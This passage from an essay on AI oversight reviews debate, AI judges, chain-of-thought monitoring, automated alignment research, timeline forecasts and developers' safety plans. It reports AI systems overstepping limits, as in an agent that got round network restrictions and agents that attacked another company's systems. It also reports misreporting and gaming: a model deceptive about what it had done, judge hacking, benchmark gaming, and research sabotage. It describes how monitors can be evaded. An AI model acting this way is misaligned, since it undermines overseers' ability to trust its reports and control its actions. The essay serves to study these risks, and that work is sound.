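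Others argue that the reorganizations moved safety work closer to the models. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in this but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, similarly said the 2026 reorganization would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models. Critics quoted by The Next Web reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product.

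Chen's argument is stronger for debate and critiques than it would be for tests that decide whether a model is safe to release. Debate and critiques are training methods, so they have no effect unless they are part of the training pipeline, whereas release tests need to be independent of the people who want to ship the model.

Pachocki provides some evidence that AI supervision of AI, still a proposal in 2018, is now routine. He writes that developers make modern assistants in large part by training them on rewards, which usually come from an AI evaluator.

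But Pachocki is describing plain RLAIF, the baseline in Google DeepMind's experiment, in which the solver learned to fool the judge. OpenAI has published nothing showing that it now regularly uses debate opponents, task decomposition or weak-to-strong methods in training. The company may have adopted the AI judge without the methods meant to keep the judge accurate.

OpenAI could also be using critics without saying so. McAleese and colleagues had a working critic in 2024, and someone at OpenAI has probably built on it.

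Even if absorption is the right account, it affects which methods survive. A product team will keep a critic that finds more bugs, because it makes the model better at its job. The team has less reason to fund a guarantee against exploration hacking, which would improve no benchmark and might slow training. Most of the people now working on such guarantees are at Google DeepMind, AISI and universities.

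## Forecasts of the deadline and expert views of readiness

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of human-level AI range from 2027 to 2050. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it exists because forecasters are predicting different events.

### When the systems may arrive

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

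The group's views have changed quickly. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an easier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At that milestone, a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's dates moved only slightly earlier in August, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

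The November change was mainly a response to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about 80% of a doubling if speed-ups multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

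One reason for caution is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no major bottleneck ahead, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. The forecasting model is also in doubt, because in August even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues couldn't reach strong conclusions about why it failed. Their simpler extrapolations point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several rely on data from Anthropic, so those could all be wrong for the same reason.

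OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target, not a forecast, although Sam Altman called it "plausible" when he announced it in October 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. By its own assessment, OpenAI met an earlier target on time, in September 2026, with a "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

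Other forecasters give much later dates, for more demanding events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 if it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 2047. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the survey's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform top professionals across non-physical work and to cost no more than five times as much as a person.

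Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and 50% by 2033 in early 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). By July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a forecast of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To qualify, that system must also have robotic skills, such as assembling a model car.

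| Forecaster | Event | Condition or status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI researchers that can replace the best human ones | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Company target | March 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July | First general AI system, including robotics | Median of many users | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May | AGI across non-physical work, with a limit on cost | If it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

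Recent experience somewhat favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. But forecasters who were right about those 18 months may still be wrong about when AI will outperform professionals across most office work. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that none of the groups it reviewed is especially reliable, and that their forecasts neither establish nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon.

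### The date that matters for oversight

Supervisors need better methods once AI systems do consequential work that people can't check. None of these events quite marks that deadline, because systems could do such work without being cheap, able to assemble a model car, or as good as people at most jobs.

That date will differ by field. In formal mathematics, a program can check every proof, so people may only have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. In software, tests catch many errors but not all. The example paper would already be too much for one hurried reviewer to check. In conceptual research, people may not notice that they have lost the ability to judge the work, because a bad argument whose flaws they can't find looks the same to them as a good one.

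OpenAI's published figures are one sign that the deadline is getting closer. Its research organization now records 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, the agents were still doing less work than the people. A researcher who only reviewed would have about two hours and 35 minutes for each agent-workday, and in practice researchers have much less. The ratio measures the amount of work, not how hard it is to check, and much of the work may be routine. People also still follow the work closely enough to correct it. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

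Models also seem to manage much longer tasks when the work is easy to check. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources than on METR's standard tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons are a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. So a model with a horizon of ten hours on METR's tasks might manage 200 hours of easily checked work, or five working weeks, but only three to five hours of a company's ordinary work.

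This is fairly good news for oversight, since models are most advanced at work that programs can check. If the pattern holds, the headline capability figures will make the deadline for fuzzy work look closer than it is. But real projects mix both kinds of work. An agent that can write five weeks' worth of code that passes its tests can also draw many conclusions from that code that no test checks.

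A company may also be unsure whether it has reached an important threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Since two organizations with access to much of the same internal data can disagree about this, a clear signal is unlikely when supervision stops working.

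Developers could estimate their own deadline more directly by planting known errors in AI-written work and counting how many the reviewers find. OpenAI used this method on short programs when it tested CriticGPT. If developers repeated such tests every few months, separately for code, statistics and written arguments, they would learn more about their deadline than they could from any forecast of AGI.

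### What researchers expect of the methods

We can't infer from the dates in the table whether oversight will be ready. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are "not on track" to align a superhuman AI researcher. That judgment is about alignment as a whole, so someone could agree with it and still think that debate is going well. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI says it doesn't know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors that can then do the same.

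The researchers who know debate best have also been cautious. Buhl and colleagues, Bowkis and colleagues, and Barnes all described what debate lacked but did not say when those gaps might be filled.

Google DeepMind had hoped to demonstrate debate on a realistic task by the end of 2025. The work was planned to take less than a year, but it has taken about a year and a half and arguably isn't finished. If a three-year plan starting now slipped by the same proportion, it would end in 2032 instead of at the end of 2029. One delay is very little evidence, though, and OpenAI's four-year Superalignment plan doesn't provide a second example, because the company closed the team within the first year.

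Researchers also disagree about how long debate has to keep working. Its supporters often say that it only has to work on systems capable enough to help align their successors, so it doesn't matter that it would eventually fail against a vastly more intelligent system. Sceptics reply that nobody can predict how capable a system can become before debate fails. They also suspect that debate might become dangerous sooner than some alternatives, because it rewards models for winning arguments. Some would rather have researchers study the assumptions behind debate than design more protocols.

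The sceptics seem right that not knowing the limit is a serious problem. A developer that trains stronger and stronger models by debate might discover the limit only by passing it, and judge hacking can make a failure look like a success. The scaling estimates by Engels and colleagues are a start, but they come from models not trained to win debates. Supporters could accept all of this and still continue the work, because the experiments that would locate the limit mostly require running debates.

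To put a probability on readiness, forecasters would need a question that an outsider could settle. They might ask, "By the end of 2029, will a frontier developer publish a controlled comparison in which training by debate makes a model more accurate on a fuzzy task, as graded by experts who did not take part in the training?" A "yes" would be far from proof that debate is dependable, but a low probability would be a clear warning to anyone planning to use it by 2030.

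### Eight years of research and three years left

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and eight years later, in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported that training by debate reduces reward hacking. If the next step of similar size, such as a convincing result on fuzzy tasks, also took eight years, it would come in 2034. As of December 2026, OpenAI's target is 15 months away and the start of 2030 is about three years away.

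This extrapolation is probably too pessimistic about the pace of experiments. For the first few years, language models couldn't debate well enough to be worth training, which is why OpenAI's team used people in 2019. Radhakrishnan tried to train debaters in 2023, without success. A trained debater that made a judge more accurate came one year later, and the result on reward hacking came three years later. Few people have worked on the problem, so a large laboratory could also speed up progress by assigning more people to it.

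But the remaining steps may well be harder than the ones so far. In the 2026 experiment, researchers could check whether training was working against an answer key, which fuzzy tasks lack. A debate judge and word limit that work for today's models may also fail for next year's, so researchers may have to repeat earlier work. And once a method works in an experiment, a developer still has to build it into a full training run and measure its effect there.

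AI could change the pace of all this, but it speeds up capability research too. Oversight will be ready in time only if

(years of oversight work left ÷ oversight speed-up) ≤ (years of capability progress left ÷ capability speed-up)

where both numbers of years assume the old pace of research. Suppose oversight needs six more years of work, and models will do uncheckable work after four more years of capability progress. Without AI help, oversight is two years late. If AI doubles the speed of both, oversight takes three years and the deadline arrives in two, so oversight is still a year late. To be on time, oversight research would have to speed up at least 1.5 times as much as capability research. The six and the four are made up, but the same reasoning applies to any numbers: a speed-up shared equally by both kinds of research can make oversight less late, but it can't put it on time.

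It isn't clear which kind of research gains more from AI help. AI agents are most useful where a program can score their attempts, as Anthropic's study of weak-to-strong methods showed, and they may also be useful for proofs about debate protocols. But experiments with human judges still take human time, and AI help is hardest to check on fuzzy questions, such as whether a good result in mathematics justifies trusting a method elsewhere. METR's estimate of a doubling is also for well-specified tasks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It would therefore be wrong to assume the same gain for oversight research.

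Speeding up individual work also speeds up a whole field by less. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but the company's overall progress only about doubled. Such self-reports are hard to interpret, but oversight researchers may feel 12 times as productive while their field moves only slightly faster.

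Developers can also gain time by slowing capability research. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so. METR, which was studying Anthropic at the time, later reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

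## What the short-timeline plans ask of these methods

People who plan for near-superhuman AI before 2030 rarely assume that debate, amplification or weak-to-strong methods will be finished by then. Some still rely mainly on these methods, while others hardly need them. All have a fallback, usually automated research, monitoring, or a slowdown like the one Amodei called for.

### Four jobs for oversight

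Of the short-timeline plans, Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (September 2024) depends most on these methods. Bowman led the sandwiching experiment and runs a safety research group at Anthropic. He assumes that if AI can replace people in every job that allows remote work, including AI research, it will probably do so this decade. Before then, a developer has to learn how to get useful research out of such systems without disaster. Bowman calls scalable oversight the "central pillar" of this work, especially methods for training trustworthy agents on complex, open-ended tasks. He doesn't want a method that needs experts to watch the system constantly, because the company also has to sell the system. The essay is a personal view, and he expects most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

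Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible and proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model, and amplified oversight is important here because it is used to tell good behaviour from bad. Ideally, the overseer would judge as well as a person who understood all the system's reasons and had unlimited time to think about them. The second line of defence is to monitor the model and limit its access, as an employer might with an employee who could be disloyal.

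In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI already wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the first line of defence is to avoid rewarding models for reward hacking, by using cleaner training data and graders that penalize cheating. This depends on oversight, because a grader can penalize only the cheating it recognizes. The guidelines also include live monitoring and operational rules. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a model as a grader, in case that model later turns out to be misaligned.

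Anthropic's roadmap, introduced with the new version of its scaling policy in February 2026, lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The alignment goals include systematic measures to make Claude follow its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Better oversight could help with this, but so could tests and monitoring.

Other plans need oversight mainly to supervise automated researchers. Josh Clymer, in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), argues that developers should hand safety research to AI agents about as capable as the best human experts, once they have good evidence that the agents are trustworthy. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, says his own picture of how to solve alignment has emphasized automated alignment research. *AI 2027* is a scenario, not a recommendation, but the company in it follows a similar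 strategy, using each generation of models to help supervise the next. The strategy fails when Agent-4, a model much better at research than its supervisors, turns out to have goals of its own. In one of the two endings, the company stops using Agent-4 and builds new models whose reasoning people can read.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, leaves scalable oversight for later. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), he takes seriously the possibility that AI could replace top AI researchers by around 2027, and assumes that safety research has no major breakthroughs before then. The first layer of his plan includes readable reasoning, monitoring and a better understanding of scheming, and the second includes scalable oversight and interpretability. This order makes sense if there are only two years left, since a developer can start monitoring with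 existing tools.

| Plan | Assumed date | Job for scalable oversight | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman, 2024 | This decade | Main support | Safeguards around the model, then a pause |
| Hobbhahn, 2025 | Around 2027 | Left for later | Monitoring and control |
| Clymer, 2025 | When AI matches top experts | Supervising automated researchers | Delay the handover |
| Carlsmith, 2025 | No fixed year | Supervising automated researchers | Restrain capabilities |
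| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Plausibly by 2030 | One of two main layers | Monitoring and limited access |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 2027 | Supervising automated researchers | Halt, then use models with readable reasoning |
| Anthropic's roadmap, 2026 | A series of goals | One layer among several | Other safeguards and risk reports |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Frontier training now | One layer, as graders | Monitoring, vetoes and automatic pauses |

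Containment, such as isolated computers and restricted networks, limits the damage a misaligned system can do but doesn't help anyone judge its work.

### Whether the job has shrunk

Comparing *The Checklist* with OpenAI's guidelines makes the change since 2024 look larger than it is. Bowman was describing years of research, while OpenAI's guidelines describe what to do during a training run and don't cover deployment. Comparing documents from the same company is fairer.

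OpenAI now asks less of scalable oversight than it did in 2023, when its Superalignment plan needed the method to supply the training signal for an automated researcher. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and depends heavily on other layers of protection. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which someone tries to make the model misbehave. These methods check whether training has worked, whereas scalable oversight was supposed to make it work, although a better judge could help with both. Pachocki considers the ability to check alignment techniques arguably more important at present than the techniques themselves.

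The evidence from Anthropic is more mixed. According to a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, researchers were unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time to be confident in a model that seemed aligned. This pessimism wasn't a complete reversal, because Bowman had already hedged in 2024. He wrote that safeguards around the model might matter as much as conventional alignment work, at least in the early period, because progress on them seemed easier to measure.

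Google DeepMind shows no such decline. Its 2025 approach put amplified oversight in the first line of defence. The judging has since shifted towards AI, and in 2026 Kenton and colleagues wrote that AI judgments are likely to become an increasingly important part of frontier training.

### Google DeepMind's plan for AI judges

Kenton and colleagues point out that nearly every task has some fuzzy part. Even a coding agent should write code that people can maintain, which tests can't fully check. The researchers expect developers to use current models to provide the training reward for the next generation. If next year's model writes the example paper with the leaked test questions, this year's model reads the paper and the critic's objections, and its verdict sets the reward. People write the rules of the debate, audit the results and change the rules when the audits find problems.

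Debate is meant to prevent supervision mistakes, such as rewarding the example paper. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training will find and exploit the flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something in the training counteracts this, as debate is meant to do. They don't think debate's main benefit comes from training on datasets about honesty or scheming.

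The 2018 proposal used a human judge. Replacing that person with an AI has large advantages. An AI judge can read every attempt and vote several times on each. The gap between judge and policy may also stay at about one generation, whereas the gap between people and AI keeps growing. People can then spend their limited time on rules and audits, which affect every verdict.

Doing without a human judge may also reduce safety less than it seems to. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment were wrong so often, even after a debate, that an untrained human judge would not have been much of a safeguard.

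But the 2018 proposal used human judgment as the standard, and the later proofs use an oracle to represent that judgment. If a model replaces the human, the proofs can show only that debate leads to what the model would accept. If that model has a consistent blind spot, the next generation is rewarded for work whose flaws the judge misses, and then judges the generation after that. Suppose this year's model never checks whether test questions have leaked. Next year's model gains nothing by checking, so it may not check either.

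Only the audits can reliably correct this, and they have limits. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen verdicts and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the judge is wrong less than about 1% of the time. In a training run with ten million verdicts, that still allows up to about 100,000 mistakes. If the auditors would notice only half of all mistakes, the 1% figure rises to about 2%. If they never notice some kind of mistake, they can't tell from a clean audit how common it is.

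The plan also weakens the separation between the judge and the system it supervises. Unlike a human judge, an earlier model from the same family might have a reason to help the system cheat, if it has picked up similar goals. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that developers could sometimes run a full debate after training, while the model is in use, to try to catch bad behaviour.

### Automated alignment research

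If people can't finish the oversight research in time, AI systems might do it. The first priority Pachocki lists for OpenAI is to build an automated researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself. He doesn't expect a satisfactory theory of how models generalize soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

In Bowman's plan, automated researchers would have an even harder job. They would do much of the work during a middle period, when AI is about as good as people at research but not dramatically better. By the end of that period, the developer must have "fully, perfectly" solved the core of alignment, or a related problem that is almost as hard and whose solution rules out a catastrophic loss of control. After that, systems may be able to undermine any remaining safeguards. Bowman lists no tasks for the last period because he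 hopes there won't be any left.

So far the evidence comes from problems that a program can score. In the August 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, agents worked on ten alignment failures. That study is closer to what a developer needs than the April study of weak-to-strong training, because reducing deception is itself an alignment goal, while a high score for performance gap recovered (PGR) is only a proxy for one.

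But fixing failures that public benchmarks can measure doesn't show that the agents could fix one that nobody knows how to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. The same problem arises when an agent selects a method because it improves a benchmark score. The method might make a model less deceptive, or it might make the model better at recognizing questions about deception. To tell which happened, researchers would need tests that resemble real use and that the agents had no chance to optimize against.

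A more basic objection is that the plan seems to require the thing it is supposed to produce. Developers can use a safety result from an AI researcher only if they can check it or have good reason to trust the researcher. But they wanted help because they couldn't check such work, and they can't trust the researcher until they have solved a large part of alignment. The 2025 post from Anthropic describes two ways this could end if the models are inclined to sabotage research. Either developers can't trust their best tools and lose most of the benefit, or they "foolishly trust them" and don't notice the sabotage.

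The usual reply is that the problem can be solved in stages. Bowman says that a developer doesn't need to align the first automated researchers perfectly, since nobody would trust them with the highest-stakes decisions. He also expects people to be able to follow, at least loosely, how these systems succeed. Clymer's proposal makes the first handover easier by limiting it to agents about as good as human experts. Carlsmith suggests starting with experimental alignment research, where results are easier to evaluate, and using it to improve the evaluation of conceptual work.

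This is a good answer to the charge that the plan is circular. People can check some useful research now, and some of that research could help them check more. But at every stage, the range of work people can check has to grow at least as fast as the range of work the next models do. Nobody has shown that it will, and the scaling estimates by Engels and colleagues aren't encouraging. A developer could take smaller steps between generations, but then the process would need more stages and more time.

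For the last and hardest stage, a commenter on Bowman's essay wants developers to build AI systems that people can defer to even on difficult, high-stakes questions where nobody checks the answers. These systems would need to be free of serious misalignment, have good philosophical judgment, and make a real effort on questions where people could hardly tell if they didn't. The commenter sees few plausible research programmes for solving alignment perfectly, and expects all of them to fail.

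Anthropic's April announcement raised the related concern that even honest AI researchers might produce what it calls an "alien science", with ideas and results that people find very hard to verify. Anthropic concluded that automated researchers need evaluations they can't tamper with, and that people have to inspect their methods as well as their results.

Automated research also makes part of this work due earlier. Developers who plan to use AI researchers to finish developing oversight for superhuman AI by 2030 need adequate oversight of those researchers when the work begins. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, so on that schedule developers would need to solve this easier version of the problem almost two years before 2030.

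### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Monitoring can start sooner, because current models already write out their reasoning. If training rewards only the result and not this chain of thought, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. As models rely more on this reasoning, monitoring it reveals more of what makes them capable. Pachocki says that OpenAI has tried to train this way since its first reasoning models, and that it hid the reasoning from users of o1-preview partly to avoid pressure to make it look good.

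The method has been useful for research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI added that these results depended on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, and that the field wasn't prepared for models with opaque reasoning that know when they are being tested.

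The rule that graders shouldn't see a model's reasoning turned out to be hard to follow. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that AI graders had read the reasoning during some training of recent models, and that their scores had influenced the reward. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't damaged its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis. The September guidelines therefore repeat the rule. Debate training can follow it by keeping the debaters' reasoning private, as Google DeepMind's did.

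In September 2026, Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on this kind of monitoring. One reason is that models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning or doing without it. The other is that their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the line between what training may and may not grade is blurring.

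A developer that runs hundreds of agents on one research project will want to reward them for sending each other clear, accurate messages. But if the agents do much of their thinking in those messages, they also learn from the reward which thoughts look good. The developer then has to choose between supervising the work more closely and preserving a reliable record of how the agents did it.

Pachocki doesn't think these problems are necessarily insurmountable. OpenAI is working on combining the written reasoning with signals from inside the network. It has also published tests that measure how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning, with results going back to o3, so that others can track any decline. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations assess its models and safeguards. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo Research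 will spend four months there and examine four claims. One is that if a model reasoned about subverting its developers, they could detect it.

Monitoring also depends on scalable oversight. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an OpenAI system in which classifiers inspect the network's activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to people, who are supposed to pause the affected activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

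In monitoring, an AI investigator decides which of another AI system's actions a person will see. This is easier than judging a research paper, because the investigator is looking for things like data theft and unauthorized access, and because the watched model is not, or should not be, trained to get past it. But if the watched model becomes much more capable than the investigator, the investigator may need the same help that a debate judge needs. Monitoring is a good hedge against oversight arriving a year or two late, but a much worse one against oversight never working, because monitoring and oversight both become harder as models improve.

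### Slowing down

The remaining fallback is to wait. When Bowman wrote *The Checklist*, Anthropic's scaling policy required the company to pause deployment or further scaling if it couldn't make the risks acceptable. Bowman wanted the company to prepare for a pause with no guaranteed end date, which in the worst case could threaten its survival. Under the 2026 version, Anthropic no longer promises to pause in every such case.

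In practice, both companies slowed down more in 2026 than before:

- In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as Help Net Security reports.
- In September, an agent in training got round OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.
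- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that this had nothing to do with any safety incidents, according to InfoCom.

These pauses were real sacrifices, and they show that a leading developer can stop for a while. But they lasted weeks, and the oversight methods probably need years. The commenter on Bowman's essay wants a delay of perhaps five years or more between AI that can do all human research and AI that is wildly superhuman. OpenAI's two completed pauses total 25 days, a little over 1% of five years.

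What researchers do during a pause also matters. OpenAI used its August pause to test and strengthen its research systems and expand monitoring, but some of its other restrictions made research harder. After the Hugging Face incident in July, in which its agents attacked another company's systems, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on research tasks that involved executing code or using tools with access to the internet. Help Net Security reported in August that many tasks were still on hold, although OpenAI was prioritizing moving safety work into secure systems. Experiments with trained debaters also need frontier models. A pause on all large training runs would therefore delay some of the research it was meant to allow time for, so developers would have to exempt oversight experiments or run them on older models.

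Developers also need to know when to stop. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, on these problems. It is encouraging that the company acted on the results, but these were problems that existing tests could detect. Judge hacking raises a model's scores, so it gives developers no signal to pause. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so even outside auditors have little they can cleanly verify.

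Altman and Brockman's proposed limits would avoid part of this difficulty by tying slowdowns to capability. As InfoCom explains, they would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models could pass each limit. In principle, this would stop a developer that didn't know its oversight had failed, as long as passing the next limit required evidence about oversight.

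Pachocki acknowledges two problems with perplexity as a measure. It is hard to compare between laboratories, and it misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Without enforcement, a careful developer that stopped would still lose ground to its competitors, which common limits are meant to prevent.
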